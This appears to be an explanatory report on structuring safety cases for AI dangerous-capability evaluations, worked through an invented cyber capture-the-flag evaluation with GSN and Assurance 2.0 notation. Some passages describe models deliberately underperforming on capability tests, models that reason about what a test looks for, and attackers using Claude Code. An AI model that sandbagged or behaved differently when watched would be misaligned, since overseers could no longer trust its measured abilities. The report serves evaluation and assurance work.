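Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, even if the tests look different, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed both checks for psychological tests in 1959, and several groups, including Salaudeen and colleagues in 2025, have argued for applying them to AI benchmarks.

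The developer could rank twenty models by how many of the 40 tasks each one solves, then compare this with a ranking by another method. For example, security experts might rate the advice each model gives to novices on a practice network. If the two rankings have little in common, at least one of them is not measuring help to novices.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose rankings depended on answer formatting. Among the rest, benchmarks of the same capability tended to agree, but those with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or ranked the models in opposite orders. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the benchmarks were poorly built, because a word like "bias" may cover several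 different things.

Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). Two collections of capture-the-flag puzzles might therefore agree largely because both require a model working alone to find a string. Agreement between the 40 tasks and the experts' ratings would be much better evidence, because the two methods have little in common.

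Comparing a test's results with those of other tests can show that it measures something other than the risk. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

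If the 40 tasks ranked models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, the developer would learn little from them that it hadn't learned from the quiz. The claim that the score measures the risk could still hold, since general ability may be just what makes a model useful to a novice. Desai and colleagues were likewise unable to separate knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks.

A score that reflects the model's willingness is worse, because someone who later gets around its refusals could use its full ability.

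Anthropic describes a similar problem in tests of how models respond to people in distress. According to Ryan, the company points out that a model could score well on a test of refusal rates by refusing every question about suicide and self-harm, without supporting a person in crisis or directing them to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for grant applicants, it also asks for both to count as failures. Data from Desai and colleagues support measuring the two kinds of failure separately, since models that did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on benchmarks of unnecessary refusal.

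The 40 tasks test a specific capability, so they are not a safety evaluation in Anthropic's sense, which is a test of what a model tends to do. Refusals distort both kinds of test. They make an unhelpful model look safe in the crisis example, while in the cyber evaluation they hide what the model is capable of. The developer can check for this by counting refusals in the 34 failed transcripts and by running the tasks on a version of the model trained not to refuse.

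Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers models that temporarily do worse on dangerous-capability tests, either because people told them to or by their own choice. One check is to train the model briefly on similar puzzles. If its score jumps, the original 6 probably didn't reflect its full ability.

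### Prediction of an outside result

The most persuasive evidence would show that the score predicts something that matters outside the test. In software engineering, for example, a project's maintainers can judge code that passed an automatic test.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, and the researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four.

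In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Relative to that baseline, the maintainers' approval rate for the AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Outside results like this one have measurement errors of their own. Without the baseline, the gap would have been 35 points, and part of it would have reflected how much maintainers' opinions vary.

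Each model had one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the measured gap may be out of date.

In both studies the automatic score overstated how useful the models were, which is the safer direction of error for an inability argument. The cyber evaluation could easily err the other way. A model working alone may get stuck on something that a novice would notice and correct, so the two together may succeed at tasks that the model fails alone.

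Testing the validity claim requires human participants. Business Standard reports that Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether an intervention changes the behavior. The 40 tasks are only observational, but the validity claim is causal because it is about how much access to the model changes what novices achieve.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the required experiment. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups had the internet and up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Leading models were already beating experts on several biology benchmarks. Experts and experienced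 forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and 12% of the group without them. The actual figures were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and its results are compatible with a completion rate 2.6 times as high in the group with models. That group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the trial does show that the benchmark scores were a poor guide to how many novices would finish.

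In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by about four. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without access did about equally well.

A developer should be wary of citing the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence that low-scoring models, or any models, give novice hackers little help. Laboratory work depends on manual skill, which may be why both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a cyberattack can take place entirely on a computer, as the tasks in the second study did.

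There is less evidence about hacking itself. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close AI assistance brings someone with no experience of penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) to the results of people who attempted a national capture-the-flag challenge. It reports signs that the AI helped the learner work strategically at a faster pace. Testing a person who uses a model is more relevant to the validity claim than testing the model alone. However, the study still measures success at puzzles, so it doesn't show whether puzzles resemble attacks.

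### The threshold is a claim of its own

The written claim contains two numbers that need different support. The limit of 5 points is a value judgement about how much extra risk is acceptable. The threshold of 10 tasks rests on the empirical claim that models scoring below it stay within that limit.

A set of tasks can rank models perfectly and still mislead because the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose a trial on a practice network gives these results:

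| Help available to novices | Tasks the model solves alone | Novices who break in |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | – | 5% |
| Model A | 3 | 6% |
| Model B | 8 | 14% |
| Model C | 15 | 30% |

Models with higher scores help more, so the tasks work as intended. But model B passes the test even though it adds nine points, which is over the 5-point limit. On these figures, the limit falls between 3 and 8 solved tasks, so the developer's own model, which solved 6, could be above or below it.

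OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which the ranking of models matched their behavior in production better than their absolute scores did. Models that scored better on one evaluation also tended to behave better in production. But models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Such an evaluation is useful for comparing two models, but a fixed pass mark would need separate evidence from production.

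Justifying a threshold with a human baseline costs less than running a trial with several models. The developer could give the 40 tasks to students who have just finished a first security course, under the same limits on time and tools. If the students typically solve about 10, the developer can argue that a model with a lower score would be less helpful than a beginning student.

That argument has two weak points. It still needs evidence that a beginning student's help would not make a novice dangerous. Also, people and models have different strengths, so a student and a model with equal scores may not be equally useful. A model that solves 6 puzzles may remember thousands of published vulnerabilities and answer questions all night, which no student can do. To make the baseline measure help, the developer could pair some novices with a student and others with the model, and compare how the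 pairs do.

Chance also affects the score. If the 40 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and models become dangerous when they can solve a quarter of the pool (10 tasks in 40), a model exactly at that level would still solve fewer than 10 about 44% of the time. To reduce this chance to 5% or less, the developer would have to require a score below 6, and the model that scored 6 would fail. The developer could instead use more tasks, so that luck has less influence on the result.

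Anthropic's priority steps include defining what to measure before testing and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell a meaningful difference from noise. If a developer sets a threshold of 10 only after seeing a score of 6, the model is certain to pass.

### Why this evidence is harder to complete

Checking the validity claim as directly as an auditor checks a grade would require knowing how many novices broke into companies with the model's help and how many would have done so without it. Nobody has those numbers, and breaking into real companies to get them would be illegal.

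Some harm from AI-assisted hacking is now visible. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organizations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic reported that campaign in late 2025, and by September 2026 it had found criminals and hacktivists running similar ones. Such incidents can show which steps the 40 tasks leave out, but they can't provide a success rate for novices because they don't show how many people tried and failed, or what the attackers would have managed without the model.

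The release decision also removes some of the evidence. If developers withhold every model that solves 10 or more tasks, or release it only with safeguards, nobody learns what novices would have done with it without safeguards. A threshold could therefore be too strict for years without anyone finding out.

A trial on a practice network avoids these problems, but then the developer has to argue that success there resembles success against a real company. The laboratory trial has the same limitation, because Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and divided the process into separate tasks.

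The trial would also have to be large. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with a search engine alone and the model really adds nothing. For an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the increase is below 5 points, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235

The two groups would need about 470 people in total, three times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which was the largest of its kind. If the model really added 2 points, the trial would have to be even larger. It would also test only one model, whereas the validity claim covers every model that solves fewer than 10 tasks.

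Trial results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. They expect novices to get better at getting help from models as people become more familiar with them and interfaces improve. A model with the same score of 6 could then give a novice more help than it did when the developer set the threshold.

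## Where to put the two claims in the argument

The developer of the invented cyber evaluation now has two claims, and much more evidence for the first than for the second. Where the developer puts them in the safety case matters, because a reviewer reading a diagram from the top sees some claims at once and others only after opening a second document.

### A second argument about confidence

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed splitting a safety case into two linked arguments, a safety argument about the system and its hazards and a *confidence argument* that gives reasons to believe the safety argument. They were reacting to cases that mixed the two and included anything with a "possible bearing on the safety of the system". They write that such cases grew long and rambling, and that readers easily overlooked the weak points.

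Their sorting rule requires every goal in the safety argument to be a claim about the system, its parts or the properties of either. A test report may appear there only as a solution or as context. In the cyber evaluation, "the model solves fewer than 10 of the 40 tasks" can be a goal because it describes the model. "The grader accepts every correct flag" and "the 40 tasks resemble real attacks" both describe the test, so they belong in the confidence argument.

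The two arguments meet at *assurance claim points*, which are small, named black rectangles on the links of the diagram. Each link represents an assertion, and the claim point shows where to find the reasons for believing it. For a link between goals, the assertion is that the lower goals, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. For a link to context, the assertion is that the information is right for that place, for example that the hazard list is the relevant one. For a link to a solution, the assertion is that the evidence is good enough for the goal above it.

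Hawkins and colleagues give a two-branch pattern for solutions. Branch CC10 contains the argument that the evidence is trustworthy, and branch CC20 contains the argument that it is appropriate to use it here. In each branch, the safety case author gives the support, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge and explains why they are tolerable.

Their insulin pump example applies the same pattern to context and shows how trustworthiness differs from appropriateness. The safety argument cites the pump's design document. The word processor may have corrupted the file, or somebody may have cited the wrong version, and both are doubts about the document's trustworthiness. The doubt about appropriateness is that patients may have altered their pumps, in which case even a flawless document would describe a different pump from the one in use.

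Trustworthiness is usually the easier branch to argue. Keeping it separate lets an author who has finished it see that the claim that the score measures the risk still lacks evidence. The developer of the cyber evaluation is in this position, with three independent regradings of the transcripts to support trustworthiness but only one expert's opinion of the tasks to support the other claim.

### How the goal above the evidence changes the placement

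In this form, the main argument for the cyber evaluation is short:

- G1: The model is acceptably safe to release, as far as helping novices attack computer systems is concerned.
  - G2: A month's access to the model raises novices' success at breaking into a mid-sized company's network by less than 5 percentage points.
    - *Claim point 1, on the link between G2 and G3*
    - G3: The model solves fewer than 10 of the 40 tasks, as the specification counts them.
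      - *Claim point 2, on the link between G3 and Sn1*
      - Sn1: The evaluation report, which gives a score of 6.

The harness claim belongs at claim point 2. Its support goes in the trustworthiness branch and includes the tests with known answers, the regraded transcripts and the record of the model version. The appropriateness branch needs little argument here, because a report of the score under the specification is obviously the right kind of evidence for a goal about that score.

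The validity claim belongs at claim point 1, because that is where the argument moves from puzzles to break-ins. The developer has to justify the choice of tasks and the threshold of 10 at that point.

Now suppose the author leaves out G3 and attaches the report directly to G2:

- G1: The model is acceptably safe to release, as far as helping novices attack computer systems is concerned.
  - G2: A month's access to the model raises novices' success at breaking into a mid-sized company's network by less than 5 percentage points.
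    - *Claim point, on the link between G2 and Sn1*
    - Sn1: The evaluation report, which gives a score of 6.

A single claim point now has to cover both claims. The harness claim still concerns trustworthiness, but the validity claim is now the appropriateness branch, CC20. The model, tasks and evidence are the same as before, and only the goal directly above the evidence has changed. The validity claim belongs on the inference above that goal if the goal is that the model solved fewer than 10 tasks, and on the solution if the goal is that the model cannot give a novice much help.

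This can mislead a developer who has learned that CC20 is where validity is argued. In the longer version, the developer can truthfully write under CC20 that the report covers the same 40 tasks as the goal. The pattern then looks complete, although nobody has argued for the step from G3 to G2. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by ignoring the labels and looking for the step where the subject changes from a score to a harm.

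The longer version is better for these two claims because the diagram shows reviewers what a fault affects. For example, the newline bug makes G3 false but has no bearing on claim point 1, whereas a poor choice of tasks invalidates the link above G3 even though G3 is still true.

### What the current GSN standard allows

Claim points began as a proposal in a research paper. The Safety-Critical Systems Club added them to the GSN standard in version 3, the current one, in May 2021. One part of the standard defines them along with the rest of the notation, and another gives advice on using them.

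The standard allows claim points in more places than the 2011 paper does. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the standard, shows them on links and also on solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. The group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) uses a claim point on a solution to argue that the document is trustworthy, and one on the link above it to argue that the document is appropriate. For a set of stress tests, the testers' competence and the rigor of their work belong on the solution, while the choice of stress testing as a method belongs on the link.

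This notation can show the two claims separately even in the shorter version of the cyber argument, with a mark on the report for the harness claim and another on the link to G2 for the validity claim.

Version 3 also introduced a notation for objections. A dashed arrow with an open head means that a goal or solution challenges an element or link, and a cross over the target means that the challenge succeeded. Challenges can also be challenged. The slides connect this notation to criticism of biased safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

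The two kinds of fault in the cyber evaluation look different in this notation. The five transcripts with wrongly rejected flags are evidence against G3, so the arrow points at G3 and the cross goes over it. For the objection that no task tests whether the model can help a confused beginner, the arrow points at the link between G2 and G3. If the objection succeeds, the cross goes over the link and G3 is unaffected.

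### From something measured to something useful

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from Claims, Arguments, Evidence, keeps validity inside the main argument. Evidence first supports a claim about something measured, in a step called *evidence incorporation*. A second step, usually a *substitution*, leads from that claim to one about something useful. The substitution needs a *side-claim*, which justifies the step and requires its own support.

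*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) shows why two steps are better than one. In its example, developers want to claim that a system rarely fails when needed, as in some nuclear applications. The first draft of their argument goes straight from a test report to the reliability claim. The analyst then sees that this single step both extracts facts from the report and interprets them with a statistical model. In the second draft, the report supports the claim that the system passed a certain number of tests. That claim supports the reliability claim, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied.

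Once the measured claim stands alone, the analyst notices that it is too loose. Almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way don't count. The analyst therefore changes the claim to say that the system met that many successive demands without failing and that no other failures occurred. Similarly, the cyber evaluation's claim that "the model solved 6 tasks" needs to include how many attempts the model had at each task.

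Bloomfield and Rushby want these steps to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true as well. Their later report on confidence gives the logic. Let M be the measured claim, U the useful claim and S the side-claim. The side-claim guarantees that M is enough for U:

S → (M → U)

This is logically equivalent to

(S and M) → U

The argument therefore needs the side-claim as a premise as much as it needs the measurement. In the cyber evaluation, M is G3, U is G2, and S is the written validity claim that a model solving fewer than 10 tasks adds less than 5 points to novices' success. A developer who is certain of M but has no support for S has not supported U.

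The same report illustrates the two steps with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armor to its planes. It had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes that returned:

| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of plane | 1.8 |

The argument for armoring the fuselage is easier to fault when its two claims are separated. The measured claim is that the fuselage had the most holes of the three named sections, and the useful claim is that armor there would best improve survival. The first claim doesn't justify the second, because the count covered only planes that had survived. The figures support only the conclusion that a plane can take heavy damage to the fuselage and still return. Planes with heavy damage to the engines had not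 come back. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, recommended putting the armor where there were no holes.

Counting the holes again would have confirmed the figures but left the mistake in place. Regrading the 40 transcripts has the same limitation.

A reviewer can find the side-claims that an argument needs by writing the measured claim above the useful one and marking every word that changes. In the cyber evaluation, "solves" becomes "helps a novice", "40 tasks" becomes "a mid-sized company's network", and "fewer than 10" becomes "less than 5 percentage points". Each of these three changes needs its own justification.

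In some fields, most of this work already exists. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that specialists develop the reasoning behind a substitution separately, as a *theory* that safety cases can cite. Whoever writes the case still has to show that the theory is credible and that it applies, but need not prove it again. Statistical testing has such a theory. No comparable theory connects scores on hacking puzzles with what novices can do, so whoever writes a cyber safety case has to develop that reasoning themselves.

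### Where the harness records go

The claim that the model solved fewer than 10 tasks depends on many details of the harness, most of which would clutter a diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby handle these details through *evidence assembly*, which means collecting the results, combining them into evidence and linking them to a record of how they were produced. For a set of tests, that record covers the oracle that judged the outcomes, the test suite, the method of generating tests and measuring their coverage, the platform, and the versions of the software and requirements.

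They prefer to keep all this in one package outside the argument, managed with tools made for that kind of evidence. A cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the files, would reveal any later change to them. For the cyber evaluation, the package would contain the specification, the exact version of the harness code, the model version and settings, all 40 transcripts, the tests with known answers and the reviewers' regradings.

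The arrangement helps when something changes. After somebody fixes the newline bug and regrades the transcripts, the score in the package changes from 6 to 11. The structure of the argument stays the same, and a reviewer can see that the measured claim is now false.

The harness claim can stay in the argument even when its records go in a package. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) include three explicit claims about a test: that the oracle is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the actual software. They add a side-claim that nothing else threatens the test's soundness.

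Suppose testers thoroughly validated their oracle on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no weight unless the testers know more about how the oracle works, because the validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements. A grader checked only against the answers of older models is similarly suspect, as the CORE-Bench audit showed when stronger agents began solving tasks in unexpected ways.

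### The published cyber template, node by node

The invented evaluation is loosely modelled on the template by Goemans and colleagues, which uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence framework. The template's labels begin with C for claims, E for evidence and D for *defeaters*, which are stated reasons to doubt. An "x" marks a side-claim.

The argument starts with a threat and ends with a test result. Claim C3.1 is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a more skilled attacker at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The template replaces this with claims about two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them, each with a threshold. It then specifies how the tasks are run. The table sorts the relevant nodes by which of the two claims they support, using this report's distinction between code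 and measurement.

| Node | What it contains | Claim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| C4.x | The tasks and thresholds are adequate. | Validity |
| C5.1 | The tasks strongly indicate whether the model could help a non-expert in a realistic setting. | Validity |
| C5.2 | The thresholds separate levels of performance that differ in practical usefulness. | Validity |
| C5.x | Tasks and thresholds are the only things to check; the template assumes this. | Validity |
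| C6.x | The ways of running the tasks suit the threat. | Validity |
| C7.1 | The model got a particular result. | The measured claim, which depends on the harness |
| E7.1 | Independent reviews or second analyses rule out material errors. | Harness |
| C7.x | The test brought out the model's full ability. | Mostly validity |

Validity is covered thoroughly. Experiments and expert judgement support C5.1 and C5.2, which also have two defeaters. One is that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release it. The other is that adding up scores may not capture the full range of what a model can do in the real world.

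C7.x covers *underelicitation*, the failure to bring out everything a model can do, whether because the evaluators made too little effort (C8.1) or because the model deliberately underperformed (C8.2). The template places it beside the test result, as part of carrying out the evaluation. Under the distinction drawn earlier, however, most such faults count against validity, because a harness can follow its specification perfectly and still use a poor scaffold.

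The template has no separate claim that the harness is correct. Only E7.1 covers this, and the paper says developers *may* add such evidence to their results. A developer could therefore complete every claim in the template without asserting that the grader works. The newline bug would make C7.1 false, but a reader couldn't tell from the claims in the diagram what had gone wrong.

The paper offers some protection by telling evaluators to keep improving their prompts and tools until they see no more spurious failures, which include correct flags marked wrong. But evaluators would do this on a development set, a separate group of practice tasks, so they could still miss a broken target machine in one of the 40 real tasks. The paper also describes C7.x at one point as ensuring the evaluation was free from errors, although the claims beneath it cover only underelicitation.

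Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept and are open about their uncertainty over the details. The gap is also cheap to fill, since the harness is the part for which developers can most easily get evidence. The end of the template could look like this for the cyber evaluation:

- C7.1: The model solves fewer than 10 of the 40 tasks, as the specification counts them.
  - C7.2: The harness reported a score of 6.
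    - Evidence: the evaluation report.
  - C7.3: The harness produced the score that its specification defines.
    - C7.3.1: The grader accepts a flag in every form the specification allows and rejects everything else.
      - Evidence: tests with known answers, and planted faults that those tests caught.
    - C7.3.2: The target machines, tools and network matched the specification.
      - Evidence: reference solutions run on the same machines, and a record of the live settings.
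    - C7.3.3: The model tested was the version that the specification names.
      - Evidence: the version record.
    - C7.3.4: The harness recorded and added up the results correctly.
      - Evidence: a hand count from the transcripts.
    - C7.3.x: The harness could not have departed from the specification in any other way.
      - Evidence: E7.1, the independent review of the code and all 40 transcripts.

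C7.2 and C7.3 together entail C7.1, because if the harness reported 6 and its specification defines that as the score, the model solved fewer than 10 tasks. The first three claims under C7.3 follow Bloomfield and Rushby's division into oracle, procedure and actual software. A reviewer who finds the newline bug can now identify C7.3.1 as the false claim. The side-claim C7.3.x will never be certain, but writing it down gives the independent reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

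### One argument or two

Engineers disagree about whether to keep the confidence argument in a separate structure. In *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) accept that readers should be able to tell the two arguments apart. But they think confidence depends heavily on context, since a testing method that works for one piece of software may be inadequate for another. They therefore want readers to see the reasons for confidence beside the step those reasons support. They find that claim points make this harder, so they attach a *rationale* to each step instead, with the local confidence argument beneath it. Their software can display the main argument, the confidence argument or both.

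Their example has the same two kinds of doubt as the cyber evaluation. The main argument is that a software function works correctly because it passed its tests. The test report may be wrong because the testing process was unreliable, which is like a doubt about the harness. The testing method may also be too weak to show that the function works, which is a doubt about validity. A third doubt is that other tests or the system's operators may have reported errors that nobody fixed. The argument answers each doubt with a claim that anyone reading that step can see.

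A drawback of the rationale, which Jarzębowicz and Wardziński acknowledge, is that their notation does not show graphically whether the doubt concerns an inference, a piece of context or a solution. A GSN diagram shows this by the position of the claim point.

Experience so far doesn't settle the dispute. Hawkins and colleagues report only that their preliminary use of separate arguments made cases clearer and the main argument smaller. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried their method on a published safety case of more than 600 elements for an infusion pump. The review found 127 doubts, but the case was an unfinished draft, so it is hard to say whether that is a lot. Neither group compared how many weaknesses reviewers find under each layout.

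The argument for separation is strongest when a case is large. A hazard argument for a pump or an aircraft may have hundreds of goals, and readers lose track of the argument if every goal comes with a description of someone's qualifications. According to Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that companies include a separate confidence argument with their submissions.

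An argument from a test score is different, because the main argument is small and most of the doubt lies in one inference. In the cyber evaluation, separation leaves the main argument with four elements and two black marks. The marks look the same on the page a busy executive reads, although one leads to three independent regradings and the other to one expert's opinion that the tasks look realistic.

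The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance gives an example where separation removes a warning from the main diagram. The first version of the diagram states the assumption that all hazards have been completely and correctly identified. In the next version, a claim point on the hazard list leads to a confidence argument, and the group says the assumption is no longer required. That is reasonable if the confidence argument is good, but readers of the main diagram now see the claim point's black mark instead of a written assumption that might be false.

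The guidance also recommends a claim point where an assertion is critical, unusual or hard to support, but doesn't require one on every link. The validity assertion in the cyber evaluation is all three, so a careful author would give it a claim point. If a less careful author leaves a link without one, a reader cannot tell whether the inference is obvious or nobody examined it.

### Keeping validity in view

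An author can keep the clarity of separation and still show the weak point by stating validity as a goal in the main argument:

- G2: A month's access to the model raises novices' success at breaking into a mid-sized company's network by less than 5 percentage points.
  - G3: The model solves fewer than 10 of the 40 tasks, as the specification counts them.
  - G4: A month's access to any model that solves fewer than 10 of the tasks raises novices' success by less than 5 percentage points. *(undeveloped)*

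In GSN, a hollow diamond beneath a goal means that the goal is undeveloped and still needs support. Here it shows that the argument depends on a claim nobody has yet defended. G3 and G4 together entail G2, just as the measured claim and the side-claim together entail the parent claim in Assurance 2.0. The details of coverage, comparisons with other tests and human trials can stay in a separate document, so the main argument grows by only one sentence.

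G4 breaks the rule that goals must be about the system, because it is about the test. Its general wording, "any model", is still better than "this model". The narrower wording would get around the rule, but G4 could then be true simply because this model happens to be harmless, even if the tasks had nothing to do with the risk.

Recording G4 as an assumption instead would be a mistake, because the case would look finished although nobody had defended its most doubtful claim. A GSN assumption needs no support, and Assurance 2.0 counts a branch that ends in an assumption as complete. An undeveloped goal correctly shows that the case is unfinished.

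Developers may object that no regulator or release committee will accept a case with an unfinished goal at its center. If they have some evidence, such as one expert's opinion, they can put it under G4. A reader will then see that the whole inference from puzzles to break-ins rests on that opinion, and can decide whether it is enough. If they have none, this argument doesn't justify the release, and they need a different one, perhaps based on safeguards.

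Some relevant evidence will arrive only after release, such as any sign that novices have become better at getting help from models. Hawkins uses *operational claim points* for assertions that depend on what happens when a system is in use. They work like assurance claim points but lead to an argument about operation. A developer could put one on G4 and argue there that its monitoring would detect novices carrying out attacks that, according to the safety case, they cannot manage.

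The two claims should be equally visible. If the author draws all of C7.3 in the main diagram and gives G4 a single line, the harness will take up most of the page and the argument will look better supported than it is. It is better to give each claim one line and keep the support for both in linked documents. Hawkins similarly suggests keeping challenges that the author has answered available to readers but out of the core argument. An unanswered challenge to G4 should stay on the main diagram, because it bears directly on whether to release the model.

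## Recording what is not known about each claim

An undeveloped goal shows that support is missing, but not what is missing or how much it matters. Hawkins and colleagues record these details as *assurance deficits*, gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in a step of the argument. In one of their examples, engineers claim that a program will always return a value, but nobody has analyzed the code for infinite loops. The deficit is the uncertainty about whether the code contains one, so it exists even if the software is fine.

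### From a gap to a decision

At each assurance claim point, the safety case's author first lists what nobody has checked about the link. For each gap, the author estimates how likely filling it would be to turn up *counter-evidence*, meaning evidence against the claim. In the software example, this is the probability that an analysis would find an infinite loop. The author then estimates how sensitive the safety argument is to the gap, and either accepts the gap or addresses it.

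Hawkins and colleagues turn these steps into an argument pattern. At each claim point, the safety case's author has to show that the step has credible support, that somebody has looked for deficits, and that the remaining ones are acceptable. A deficit is acceptable if significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or if the argument is not very sensitive to the deficit. They use both reasons for the insulin pump's design document. Nobody has reported that the word processor corrupts files, and tests of the pump itself would expose an error in the document.

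In the cyber evaluation, the second ground is mainly useful for the harness claim, because the developer can often calculate the sensitivity. The model scored 6 and the argument fails at 10, so a fault that could affect at most three tasks is acceptable however likely it is, as long as no other fault uses up the same margin. The validity claim has no such margin, because G2 (the model gives novices little help) depends entirely on G4 (any model with a low score gives novices little help). The author therefore has to show that counter-evidence is unlikely. The lack of reports of novices breaking into companies with the developer's model is poor support for that, because the model is unreleased and no novice has had the chance to use it. A lack of reports of patients tampering with pumps is better evidence if patients already use similar pumps.

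Safety case authors may also overlook gaps in their own arguments. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worry that developers will try to show that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. They recommend criticism from the team itself, then from colleagues who did not work on the case, then from outsiders. Their checklist includes two errors that often hide validity gaps. One is equivocation, such as using "uplift" in a stricter sense near the top of the argument than further down. The other is circularity, such as citing an evaluation whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question.

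Hawkins wants authors to look for challenges at every level of the argument as they write it. To keep the work manageable, they should record only challenges that could seriously threaten the case. Finding none at some level is acceptable.

### What to do about a gap

Hawkins and colleagues list four responses. The first is to change the system, as when engineers add a hardware backup because they cannot show that the software is reliable enough. The cyber developer could retrain the model without material on exploiting software. The second is to change how people use the system, for example by releasing the model only to vetted security professionals. The third is to change the argument, perhaps by adding an independent source of evidence, such as experts' ratings of the model's advice. The fourth is to gather more evidence for the confidence argument, for example by regrading transcripts.

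Hawkins's later version of the method also allows rebutting a mistaken challenge and monitoring for counter-evidence once the system is in use. One challenge can need two responses. To address the concern that an infusion pump's list of hazards is incomplete, Hawkins defends how engineers drew up the list and gives users a way to report new hazards.

No developer can close every gap. Hawkins and colleagues say the effort spent on a gap should match the risk it carries. Experts judge that risk from how likely the claim is to be false and how much damage that would do to the main argument. By this rule, regrading the same transcripts a fourth time would rarely be worth the effort.

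### A register for the cyber evaluation

Suppose the developer has a score of 6 and one expert's opinion that the tasks look realistic, but nobody has regraded the transcripts yet. A register of the main gaps could look like this, with H for the harness and V for validity:

| Gap | Likelihood of counter-evidence | Sensitivity | Response | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Nobody has reread the 34 failed transcripts. | Substantial: graders often reject correct answers. | High: four wrong rejections bring the count to 10. | More evidence | Hand grading of all 34, and tests of the grader with known answers |
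| H2. Nobody has run the reference solutions on the developer's own machines. | Moderate: capture-the-flag tasks break easily. | High: with working targets, the model might have solved four more tasks. | More evidence | Working solutions for all 40 tasks, and a new run on any task that needed repair |
| H3. The logs do not show which version of the model the harness used. | Low | Very high: a score for another version supports nothing. | More evidence | A matching version record, or a new run that logs the version |
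| V1. No task covers choosing a target, moving between machines or avoiding detection. | Substantial | High, unless novices always get stuck at a step that the tasks do cover. | Change the argument | Tasks for these steps with evidence that they predict real help, or a narrower claim |
| V2. Nobody has watched novices use the model. | Unknown: trials in biology point both ways. | Very high: G4 is about novices. | More evidence, or a restricted release | A randomized trial with novices on a practice network |
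| V3. Nobody has shown that 10 is the right threshold. | Unknown | High: a threshold of 6 or lower reverses the conclusion. | More evidence | Trials with several models that have different scores |

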